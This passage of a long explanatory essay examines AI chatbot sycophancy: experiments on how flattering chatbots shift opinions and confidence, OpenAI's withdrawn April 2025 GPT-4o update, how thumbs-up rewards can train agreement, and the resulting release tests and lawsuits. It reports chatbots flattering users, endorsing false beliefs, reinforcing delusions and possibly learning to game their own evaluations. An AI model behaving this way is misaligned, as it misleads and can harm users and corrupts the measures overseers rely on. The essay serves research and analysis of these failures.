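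Meng's objection makes the 49% figure harder to interpret. If friends approve of 80% of what they hear, a chatbot that approves of 87% is only a little more indulgent than a friend. The objection matters less for the experiments, because they compared two kinds of reply with each other.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, did include a group that got no relevant advice. Hedrih (2026) describes their three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group talked to the ordinary chatbot, one to a version told to validate their views, and one to a version told to question them. The control group talked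 about cats and dogs.

Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made opinions more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made opinions less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The ordinary chatbot did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

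An experiment that compared only the validating and questioning chatbots would have found a difference of nearly five points, almost half of it due to the questioning chatbot. If the effects in the experiments on quarrels divided similarly, nearly half of each effect came from disapproval.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When the chatbots supplied facts, people's opinions became more extreme with a sycophantic chatbot than with a disagreeable one. When they supplied none, the type of chatbot made no difference to how extreme opinions became. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

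Sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves higher relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat about abortion is unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent, so these ratings are better evidence of overconfidence than the rise in certainty about political questions, which mostly have no correct answer.

### Thirty decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, covers far more situations. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a share fund, and how much tax someone owed. Most of the decisions could affect their pay. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a lot or a little. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot,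 or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth. The table shows each chatbot's effects compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations.

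| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between them in confidence about the right direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final answer on those tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final choice on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

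The −0.03 is too small to distinguish from zero. The −0.07 and the −0.10 are also indistinguishable from zero once the analysis adjusts for differences between people and tasks.

The 0.22 reduction probably overstates how much people's views converged. Three of the tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. If a chatbot merely confused people, some in each group would switch to the other option and the gap between the groups would shrink. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with ratings of how sure people were that one option was best, the overall reduction was 0.13, still clearly above zero (95% interval 0.06 to 0.21).

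The convergence also appeared across most tasks, with the gap shrinking in 25 of the 30. In ten of those, the reduction was significant at a lenient threshold (*p* < 0.10). The gap widened significantly, by the same threshold, in only one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. If chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce one or two such results in each direction.

The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate and more certain, so it is unclear whether their calibration improved. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much, but the evidence that it improved accuracy was weaker. On tasks without a correct answer, it raised certainty significantly more than the ordinary chatbot did. People's confidence therefore seems to have depended partly on encouragement.

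### What experts had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann also described their experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the result. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming it was, 82.3% predicted it would push people with opposite leanings further apart. Only 10% predicted it would bring them together by as much as it did.

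The survey asked about sycophancy just before asking for this prediction, which may have encouraged experts to expect harm. The 110 experts who then made predictions for individual tasks also expected only a small effect, with the gap widening by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. Still, the forecast counters the possible criticism that the researchers picked tasks in which nobody would expect sycophancy to matter.

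### Why the results differ

The results disagree much less when the experiments make the same comparison. In all three sets of experiments, a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to their own view than a less agreeable one did. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiments, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. But an ordinary chatbot may be better than none. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, even though their sycophantic chatbot approved of users about as often as commercial ones do. Neither of the other two teams found that an ordinary chatbot made people more extreme than they would have been without its advice.

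The choice of comparison does not fully explain the different results. Compared with a control group, a chatbot told to validate people made their political opinions more extreme, but one told to make people confident in their leaning did not push their choices further apart. The two instructions may have differed in strength. It may also matter that one team measured attitudes and the other measured decisions. The decision experiment offers some support for this second explanation, because the more sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in people's confidence by 0.12 standard deviations but left their choices about the same. People seem to have become surer of the direction they favoured without going further in it. For example, someone who leans towards shares may become surer that they are right but still invest the same $650.

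Even so, flattery affects more than ratings. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received disapproving responses, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

The subject of the advice may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann report no significant difference between moral tasks and others (*p* = 0.30), but this is weak evidence that the two are alike. For moral tasks, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.21 to an increase of 0.07. These tasks also differ from a quarrel with a friend. Most were about what to do with a few dollars or how to treat a stranger, whereas the people discussing quarrels had already acted and had a reason to want to feel innocent. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that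 sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is involved.

### Whether users discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to flatter them and adjust for it. Suppose Ana wants to put $700 of her $1,000 into the share fund and Ben wants to put in $300, while the evidence favours $500. The chatbot shifts its advice by $100 towards whatever each of them already thinks, so it suggests $600 to Ana and $400 to Ben. Both know that it does this, correct for it, and conclude that the evidence favours $500. If they give that figure a weight of one fifth and their own opinion four fifths, Ana invests $660 and Ben $340. The gap between them shrinks from $400 to $320. In general:

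change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

Here *w* is the weight they give to the advice. If the chatbot shifted its advice by $300 when they expected a shift of $100, the two terms in the square brackets would cancel and the gap would stay at $400. This resembles what happened with the more sycophantic chatbot.

But convergence alone is not evidence that people see through flattery, because they can converge without discounting the chatbot's advice. If Ana and Ben took the original advice at face value, they would invest $680 and $320, and the gap would still shrink by $40 because the chatbot's suggestions were milder than their own opinions.

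The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by only 0.10 among the rest (*p* = 0.02). The more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by 0.03 in both groups. A simpler explanation than discounting is that regular users give more weight to a chatbot's advice, which they also rated as more useful. A larger *w* increases convergence with the ordinary chatbot but makes little difference when the terms in brackets nearly cancel. The result with the ordinary chatbot is still the best evidence for discounting, since experienced users may know better how much flattery to expect. But if they do, they should have had the same advantage with the more sycophantic chatbot, because the expected shift enters the formula in the same way.

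Participants' views of the chatbots are also evidence against deliberate discounting. Rathje and colleagues' participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval.

The evidence better supports the idea that chatbots brought people together by giving them useful information. People made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Their choices also converged more when it stated more facts or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. These last two patterns are correlations, and people who were open to changing their minds may have asked for more facts. Still, both are consistent with Rathje and colleagues' finding that opinions depended on which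 facts a chatbot supplied. They also fit the number-rule experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), where people did best with examples that weren't chosen to suit their guess.

### Whether users want more flattery

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users like it and companies train chatbots on users' approval. In their experiments, people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues' participants also preferred and chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones.

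These results show that people prefer agreement to contradiction, but not that they want more agreement than an ordinary chatbot gives. Conlon and Schwardmann found signs that they don't. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points out of five for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference could be chance. By comparison, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose a chatbot again if it ran on the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.

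Demand for sycophancy may therefore peak near the level companies already supply. Nobody in the decision experiment tried a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so the experiment did not test Meng's concern that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and put people off using them.

OpenAI's response to complaints about GPT-5 suggests stronger demand for flattery. According to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*, angry users found GPT-5's tone too "cold" when it replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI announced a day after the switch that it would bring GPT-4o back, and then made GPT-5 more sycophantic. However, the users who complained may not have been typical, and they may have missed GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery.

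Preferences may also change with use, which a one-hour experiment can't detect. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks, for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*. They found that sycophantic AI gave people immediate emotional support and changed how they approached their closest relationships. If friends come to seem to take more effort than the chatbot, people may turn to it more often, even if they would not have chosen extra flattery at first.

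### Whether chatbots are becoming more sycophantic

To look for a trend in sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Each of the 30 decisions had two messages, one for each leaning. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no clear trend since 2024. The estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year could easily be due to chance.

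This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' view that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce the harm from sycophancy. Companies may have settled on a level of sycophancy that users like and have no reason to raise or lower it.

The measure could miss some changes. About 27% of the replies raised no consideration on either side, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced, which makes models look more alike. They also had to use a different language model as the rater for additions after April 2026, so a recent rise or fall could partly reflect the change of rater. The chart places each model at its release date, although companies can alter a model later. For example, One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes GPT-4o as growing steadily more sycophantic even before the update that made this obvious.

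The researchers rated only each model's first reply, and sycophancy may grow as a chatbot learns about its user. In research reported by Penn State, models mirrored users' political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. Testers also usually reach models through a programming interface, while most people use an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two for this reason, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Conlon and Schwardmann collected replies from ChatGPT and found them about as sycophantic as those from their ordinary chatbot, but these were also replies to a single opening message.

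## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In the experiments on advice, chatbots flattered people because researchers had told them to, or because companies had trained them that way. OpenAI has described a case in which such training went wrong. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered and agreed with users too much.

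OpenAI said in a short note of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), a longer account published on 2 May, gave details of the training and testing. Outsiders can't check either account against the training data or test results, but OpenAI had little reason to invent such embarrassing details.

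### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI trains new versions of GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

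OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched how people used the new version, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

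### What OpenAI knew before the release

OpenAI was learning from feedback too, and its feedback had gaps.

| Source of information | What it indicated | How OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour | Evidence for release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Main reason for release |
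| Expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was "slightly off" | Overruled |
| Release test for sycophancy | No such test existed | Missing |
| Whether advice turned out well for users | OpenAI lists no such measure | Missing |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. That work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style.

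The user trial was badly suited to catching the problem because thumbs ratings were among its measures. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in a trial that counts them, whether its answers are good or merely pleasant. The trial shared this weakness with the new reward signal, so the agreement between them was weaker evidence of good answers than it seemed.

OpenAI now says that overruling the testers was a mistake. In hindsight it clearly was, but it's unclear from the accounts how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If they doubted most updates, their doubts were a weak warning. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good. It then won't learn how a blocked update would have turned out, just as an employer doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

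### How approval can train agreement

A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer when she rated it. If the answer fixed her spreadsheet, she may already know that it was right. If it was about a rash or a business plan, she may not find out for months, and the rating will not change unless she goes back to it. Training on such ratings can produce agreement in the following way:

1. Users mention their beliefs, some of which are false.
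2. The chatbot agrees with some of the false beliefs and corrects others.
3. Users rate the replies before they know who was right, and on average they like agreement better.
4. The reward signal therefore gives agreeing answers higher scores.
5. Training makes agreement more common, and users' reactions to the new version supply the next round of data.

Suppose 200 birdwatchers send a chatbot a recording of a garden warbler and say they think it is a blackcap. Half get a reply congratulating them on recognising a blackcap, and the other half get the correct name. A thumbs-up counts as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and no rating as 0.

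| Reply | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and wrong | 30 | 2 | 68 | +0.28 |
| Correct and unwelcome | 15 | 12 | 73 | +0.03 |

Suppose also that the main reward signal, which is imperfect but favours accuracy, gives the correct reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the correct reply scores 0.646 and the flattering one 0.536. With the same users and ratings but equal weights, the scores are 0.415 and 0.440, so the wrong answer wins. The flattering reply scores higher once the ratings have more than about 44% of the weight.

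Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how far such a difference in reward changes a chatbot's behaviour. If all agreeing replies have one reward and all corrections another, their result for an idealised form of training reduces to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with the false belief 30% of the time and β is 40. With equal weights, the gap is 0.025 and training raises agreement to 54%. With the original weights, the gap is −0.11 and agreement falls to about 0.5%. A main reward signal can therefore limit sycophancy until something dilutes that signal.

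The formula also implies that this stage of training can only amplify existing agreement, because a chatbot that never agreed with the false belief would have no agreeing replies to reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. Because they define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief, a developer would still need a way to know which beliefs are false, and thumbs ratings don't provide one.

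### Evidence from people's preferences

Researchers had described the problem well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

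To see whether people rewarded such behaviour, the researchers used a language model to describe 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

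Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 266 common misconceptions, they compared its scores for persuasive, sycophantic answers that endorsed the misconception with its scores for answers that corrected it. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects the model's tendency to give fuller answers higher scores. The test was also severe, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

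More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference for agreement occurred where the user was right.

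The most important exception here comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, much as ChatGPT's users do. When its users made invalid moral claims or misjudged a conflict with someone, the difference was 23.4 points. In a collection that sampled raters across five countries to capture diverse values, it was −2.3 points. Ratings from a chatbot's own users may therefore be particularly risky training data for advice about conflicts with other people.

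In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual explanation more directly. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. Most of it was already present after the models had learned from example answers, before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Across all nine, the change averaged only about 0.3 points. The largest later rise, 11.7 points, came when one model trained on tasks with checkable answers.

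This is good evidence that human preferences are not the source of all sycophancy, but it doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation of the April update. The three open models learned from fixed collections of paired answers, not from users' thumbs ratings. Larger models had also written many of the open models' example answers, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that those larger models may have passed on sycophancy from their own preference training. GPT-4o had been less sycophantic the week before the update, so something in the update must have caused the difference, even if earlier training had made the model susceptible.

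Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since provided better evidence about memory. In tests of 14 models, they found that placing a matching profile of the user just before her message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They used invented users and single replies, so the effect in real conversations may differ.

### New release tests

OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This may help if people tire of flattery, but satisfaction is still a form of approval. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, a recommender trained on long-term engagement shifted users' preferences more than one trained on their next reaction.

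OpenAI also promised to test models for sycophancy before release. By August 2025, it was scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Two months later, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests of how ChatGPT responds to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and to unhealthy emotional attachment.

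These tests used fixed conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes newer tests in which a simulated user reacts to the chatbot's replies, so that problems can build up over a long exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results from August 2026. The table compares each new version with its predecessor by the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's safety policies.

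| Release and test | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| October 2025: signs of delusion, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| October 2025: emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| August 2026: mental health, simulated users | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| August 2026: emotional reliance, simulated users | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| August 2026: self-harm, simulated users | 96.7% | 90.1% |

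The fall in GPT-5's sycophancy score was large, and in early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI did not say whether it used the same method to score answers in training and in the test. If it did, the model may partly have learned to produce answers that the method scored well, much as the withdrawn version had learned to please its raters. The figures also describe GPT-5 only at its launch, and OpenAI updated it later that year.

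The October improvements probably look larger than they were. OpenAI had built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older version was bound to score low. A new version that made as many mistakes overall, but on different cases, would have scored higher. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The newer tests count every reply, so a model with a high score can still fail at some point in a long conversation. If 98.1% of replies comply and failures are independent, about 32% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure. The simulated users are also deliberately difficult.

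In August 2026 the share of non-compliant replies about self-harm tripled in one kind of test, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate why the results differed. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from users than to a warning from another source. This time, however, it had checked the user trials for harmful replies as well as for signs that users were pleased. Such replies are rare in ordinary use, so the trials would have needed a great many conversations to detect even a tripling. OpenAI did not report the size of the trials.

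The 2026 results also don't measure sycophancy itself. A chatbot can comply with every policy on delusions and self-harm and still tell a user that her bad business plan is brilliant. The August 2026 document has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

### Documented and alleged harm

The withdrawn version produced harmful replies. OpenAI acknowledged that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, which it credits to Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations and received sayings in praise of hunger. The test shows how the chatbot would respond, but it harmed nobody, and OpenAI published no estimate of how many real users the update harmed.

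The update cannot explain most accounts of chatbots reinforcing delusions. It was available for less than a week, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, points out that such reports had begun earlier. Its author thought the update had made the problem much worse but did not know how often chatbots reinforced delusions. A year later, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reported that it was still largely unclear how chatbots affect the beliefs and mental health of their hundreds of millions of users.

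ProPakistani's *OpenAI Knew ChatGPT Was Dangerously Sycophantic* (2025) reports the widely quoted finding by OpenAI's safety teams that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. Some people would show such signs whether or not they used a chatbot. Without a comparison group, the figure cannot establish whether ChatGPT caused, worsened or eased any of these cases.

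On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violent attacks. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they also allege ChatGPT encourages paranoia. Florida had sued in June, and there are dozens of private suits.

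OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reports that the response centred on protections for children. That response barely addresses the claim about adults' delusions.

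OpenAI's accounts of the April update lend some support to the charge that its training made ChatGPT agreeable. They also show that the company released the update because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts. But OpenAI describes the sycophancy as unintended, and the accounts cover only one short-lived version. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so part of their case concerns whether OpenAI deceived its customers. Whether ChatGPT caused a particular person's delusions is a separate question, and Mehta and colleagues found that even a complete record of their conversations may not answer it.

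## Whether developers should be trained

The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update did not name sycophancy as the problem. People who knew more about how beliefs and confidence form might have recognised it. Celeste Kidd, one of the psychologists behind the daxxy experiments, had spoken to AI researchers on that subject on 9 December 2019, when she gave the opening keynote in Vancouver at NeurIPS, the largest annual conference on AI research.

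### What Kidd asked of developers

Kidd spent most of the address on what computer scientists should know about human cognition, as Kahn reported in *Sexual Harassment Issues Highlighted at a Leading A.I. Conference* (2019). His article is mainly about her closing remarks on sexual harassment in the field. For the rest of the talk, the notes of someone in the audience are more useful. Henry (2019), in *Notes from NeurIPS 2019*, recorded five things that she thought everyone in machine learning should know:

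1. People form and revise beliefs continuously.
2. Certainty makes people less interested in learning more.
3. Certainty depends on feedback.
4. Less feedback may encourage overconfidence.
5. People form beliefs quickly, and early evidence counts for more than later evidence.

Some of what a developer would have learned from this list in 2019 still needs qualifying. The third point leaves out the evidence, which also affected certainty in the daxxy experiments. The word "may" in the fourth point is necessary because Rouault and colleagues' participants became less confident without feedback.

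Kidd also told the audience that no platform is neutral, because the order in which people get information affects what they make of it. This is hard to dispute, since even a chronological feed favours accounts that post often. But the claim leaves open how large the effects are and which order would be better. *The AI Community Needs to Take Responsibility for its Technology* quotes a press report in which she says that the algorithms behind online content "have profound impacts on what we believe". Most later experiments on feeds found little or no effect on opinion, so "profound" overstates what the evidence now supports.

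Kidd wanted developers to accept responsibility for such effects. In an interview after her talk, published in VentureBeat's *Top minds in machine learning predict where AI is going in 2020*, she said she hoped for more awareness of how technical decisions affect real life. She called it dishonest for people in the industry to defend themselves by saying "I'm not the moderator of truth". The abstract of her talk (Kidd, 2019) also raises the possibility of using research on curiosity and learning to design systems that give people better access to the truth. Kahn reports in *The emerging disconnect between business and academic interests in A.I* (2019) that she urged researchers to look more closely at how infants and children develop.

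None of this is a call for compulsory courses. Later, in 2023, Kidd and Abeba Birhane did ask for education, but for the public, policymakers and scientists from different fields. They also wanted independent auditors to measure how knowledgeable users think a system is and how much they trust its output.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, took up a similar theme in *Curating Minds*, a 2026 keynote at the recommender systems conference RecSys. In the abstract, Mitchell describes the design of a recommender as a series of ethical choices and proposes to show how different priorities could expand people's knowledge and agency. The abstract does not mention training either. Both speakers wanted developers to see their design decisions as decisions about other people's beliefs, and training may not be the best way to bring that about.

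### Why training might help

Many of the decisions in earlier sections looked technical to the people who made them. Someone at X chose how much more a reply would count than a like, and someone at Meta decided to count a chatbot message without a heart as a negative example. A developer who has never heard of selective feedback could easily treat the Meta decision as routinely filling in missing data.

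The effects are also hard to see in the data that companies already collect. Suppose two people use a chatbot every evening, one because it corrects her tax return and the other because it agrees with him about his sister. Both give it a thumbs-up and return the next day, so their logs look the same unless somebody asks whether the users were right. VentureBeat's *Celeste Kidd on how to close the AI research gender gap* (2020) summarises part of Kidd's address as a warning that people can quickly come to believe falsehoods when a recommender maximises engagement. A team that measures only engagement would consider such a recommender successful.

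Training also takes little time. A two-hour course for 300 people takes 600 hours of staff time, roughly a third of one person's working year. That would probably be worthwhile if it led one team to measure accuracy before a release to hundreds of millions of users.

### Why companies should not rely on it

Training does not change what a company is paid for. A developer may understand that flattery raises confidence and still have to meet a target for daily users. Defenders of training can reply that accuracy and revenue conflict less than they seem to. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot to the ordinary one, and the alternative rankings slightly increased the time people spent on X. Where accuracy and revenue do conflict, I see no reason to expect a course to make developers choose accuracy, and quarterly bonuses for engagement would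 encourage them to do the opposite.

Developers also lack authority over many of the most important choices. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) notes that some questions, such as whether to build a tool at all, are matters of business ethics above the level of the development team. It calls shifting all responsibility to developers inappropriate and short-sighted, but still supports deliberation by engineers about the choices they control. OpenAI's testers had doubts, and the company overruled them. Training the managers who approve releases as well would not make it harder for them to overrule people.

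Most of the experts who forecast the results of Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment got the direction of the effect wrong, and a developer with two hours of psychology training is unlikely to do better. This is a good reason to teach developers to distrust their predictions and run a test, rather than to teach them to predict effects on belief.

People also disagree about which influence is legitimate. When X's algorithm moved users' priorities towards issues that Republicans consider important, some people would call that manipulation and others would call it a correction of what users had been missing. A developer trained to "manage" effects on belief might steer users towards her own beliefs without their consent. The best reply is to start with questions that have a known answer, where there is less to dispute, because almost nobody wants to be 90% sure and right half the time. A company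 can decline to be the moderator of truth in politics and still find out whether its product makes people overconfident about drug doses. This somewhat weakens the excuse that Kidd objected to, though it leaves the political cases unresolved.

Another objection is that the same knowledge can make a product more manipulative. VentureBeat reports that Kidd described a "Goldilocks zone" for information, between what a person already knows and what surprises them, and that people engage less with content that is too surprising. A tutor could use this to choose the next exercise, but a recommender team could use it to keep people scrolling through slightly stronger versions of what they already think. How developers use the psychology depends on what they are trying to maximise, so teaching it without changing that goal could make matters worse.

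### What ethics teaching has changed

A course may change what developers know or how they feel about a problem without changing what they do at work. Studies of ethics teaching for programmers have mostly measured feelings.

The best-known test of conduct, or something near it, examined the effect of a code of ethics rather than a course. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short descriptions of ethical problems to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked how they would respond. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computing, while the rest served as a control group. The code had no observed effect. When NC State University announced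 the result (2018), Murphy-Hill said the question now was what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

The result is weaker evidence against training than it may seem. If the 168 participants were split evenly, a comparison that used one score per person could reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more, which is larger than nearly every effect on opinion in the experiments on feeds. Reading a code shortly before answering questions is also much less training than a course, and people may not act in a real job as they say they would. The study does give good reason to doubt that a company can noticeably improve decisions by sending everyone a document.

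McNamara and colleagues' data also include weak evidence that news stories about unethical practices might work better. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Ethics in Decision Making* (2022), participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and nobody had assigned the stories at random, so the people who remembered them may simply have cared more about ethics to begin with. Researchers could test the idea by giving half of a group of developers the history of the withdrawn GPT-4o update and the other half a code of ethics, then asking both to plan a trial for a new chatbot.

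Universities have tried building ethics into ordinary computing courses, usually as one or two classes per course. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that more than 80% of students in every participating course at Harvard agreed that these classes were interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% also said that they would like to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. The students answered after the class, and their interest doesn't show that they will do anything differently because of it. Faculty found that the classes put only a modest burden on their courses.

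*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), an evaluation at Northeastern University, found that modules of no more than two class periods improved students' attitudes and increased both their motivation to address ethical questions in their field and their "expected self-mastery" in doing so. The paper describes the evaluation as only an early step towards showing that the approach succeeds.

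Expected self-mastery is a form of confidence. A student who feels better able to handle an ethical problem may be better able to handle it, or she may only feel surer, like the birdwatcher. The same difficulty affects the Ethics Attitudes and Self-Efficacy survey, in which students rate their own interest in ethics and ability to deal with ethical issues. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computing students' job searches, reports that researchers using the survey found a reproducible benefit from a first ethics module, but that several modules in one semester did not raise students' rated ability any further. Scores dropped between semesters, and new modules brought them back to the original level.

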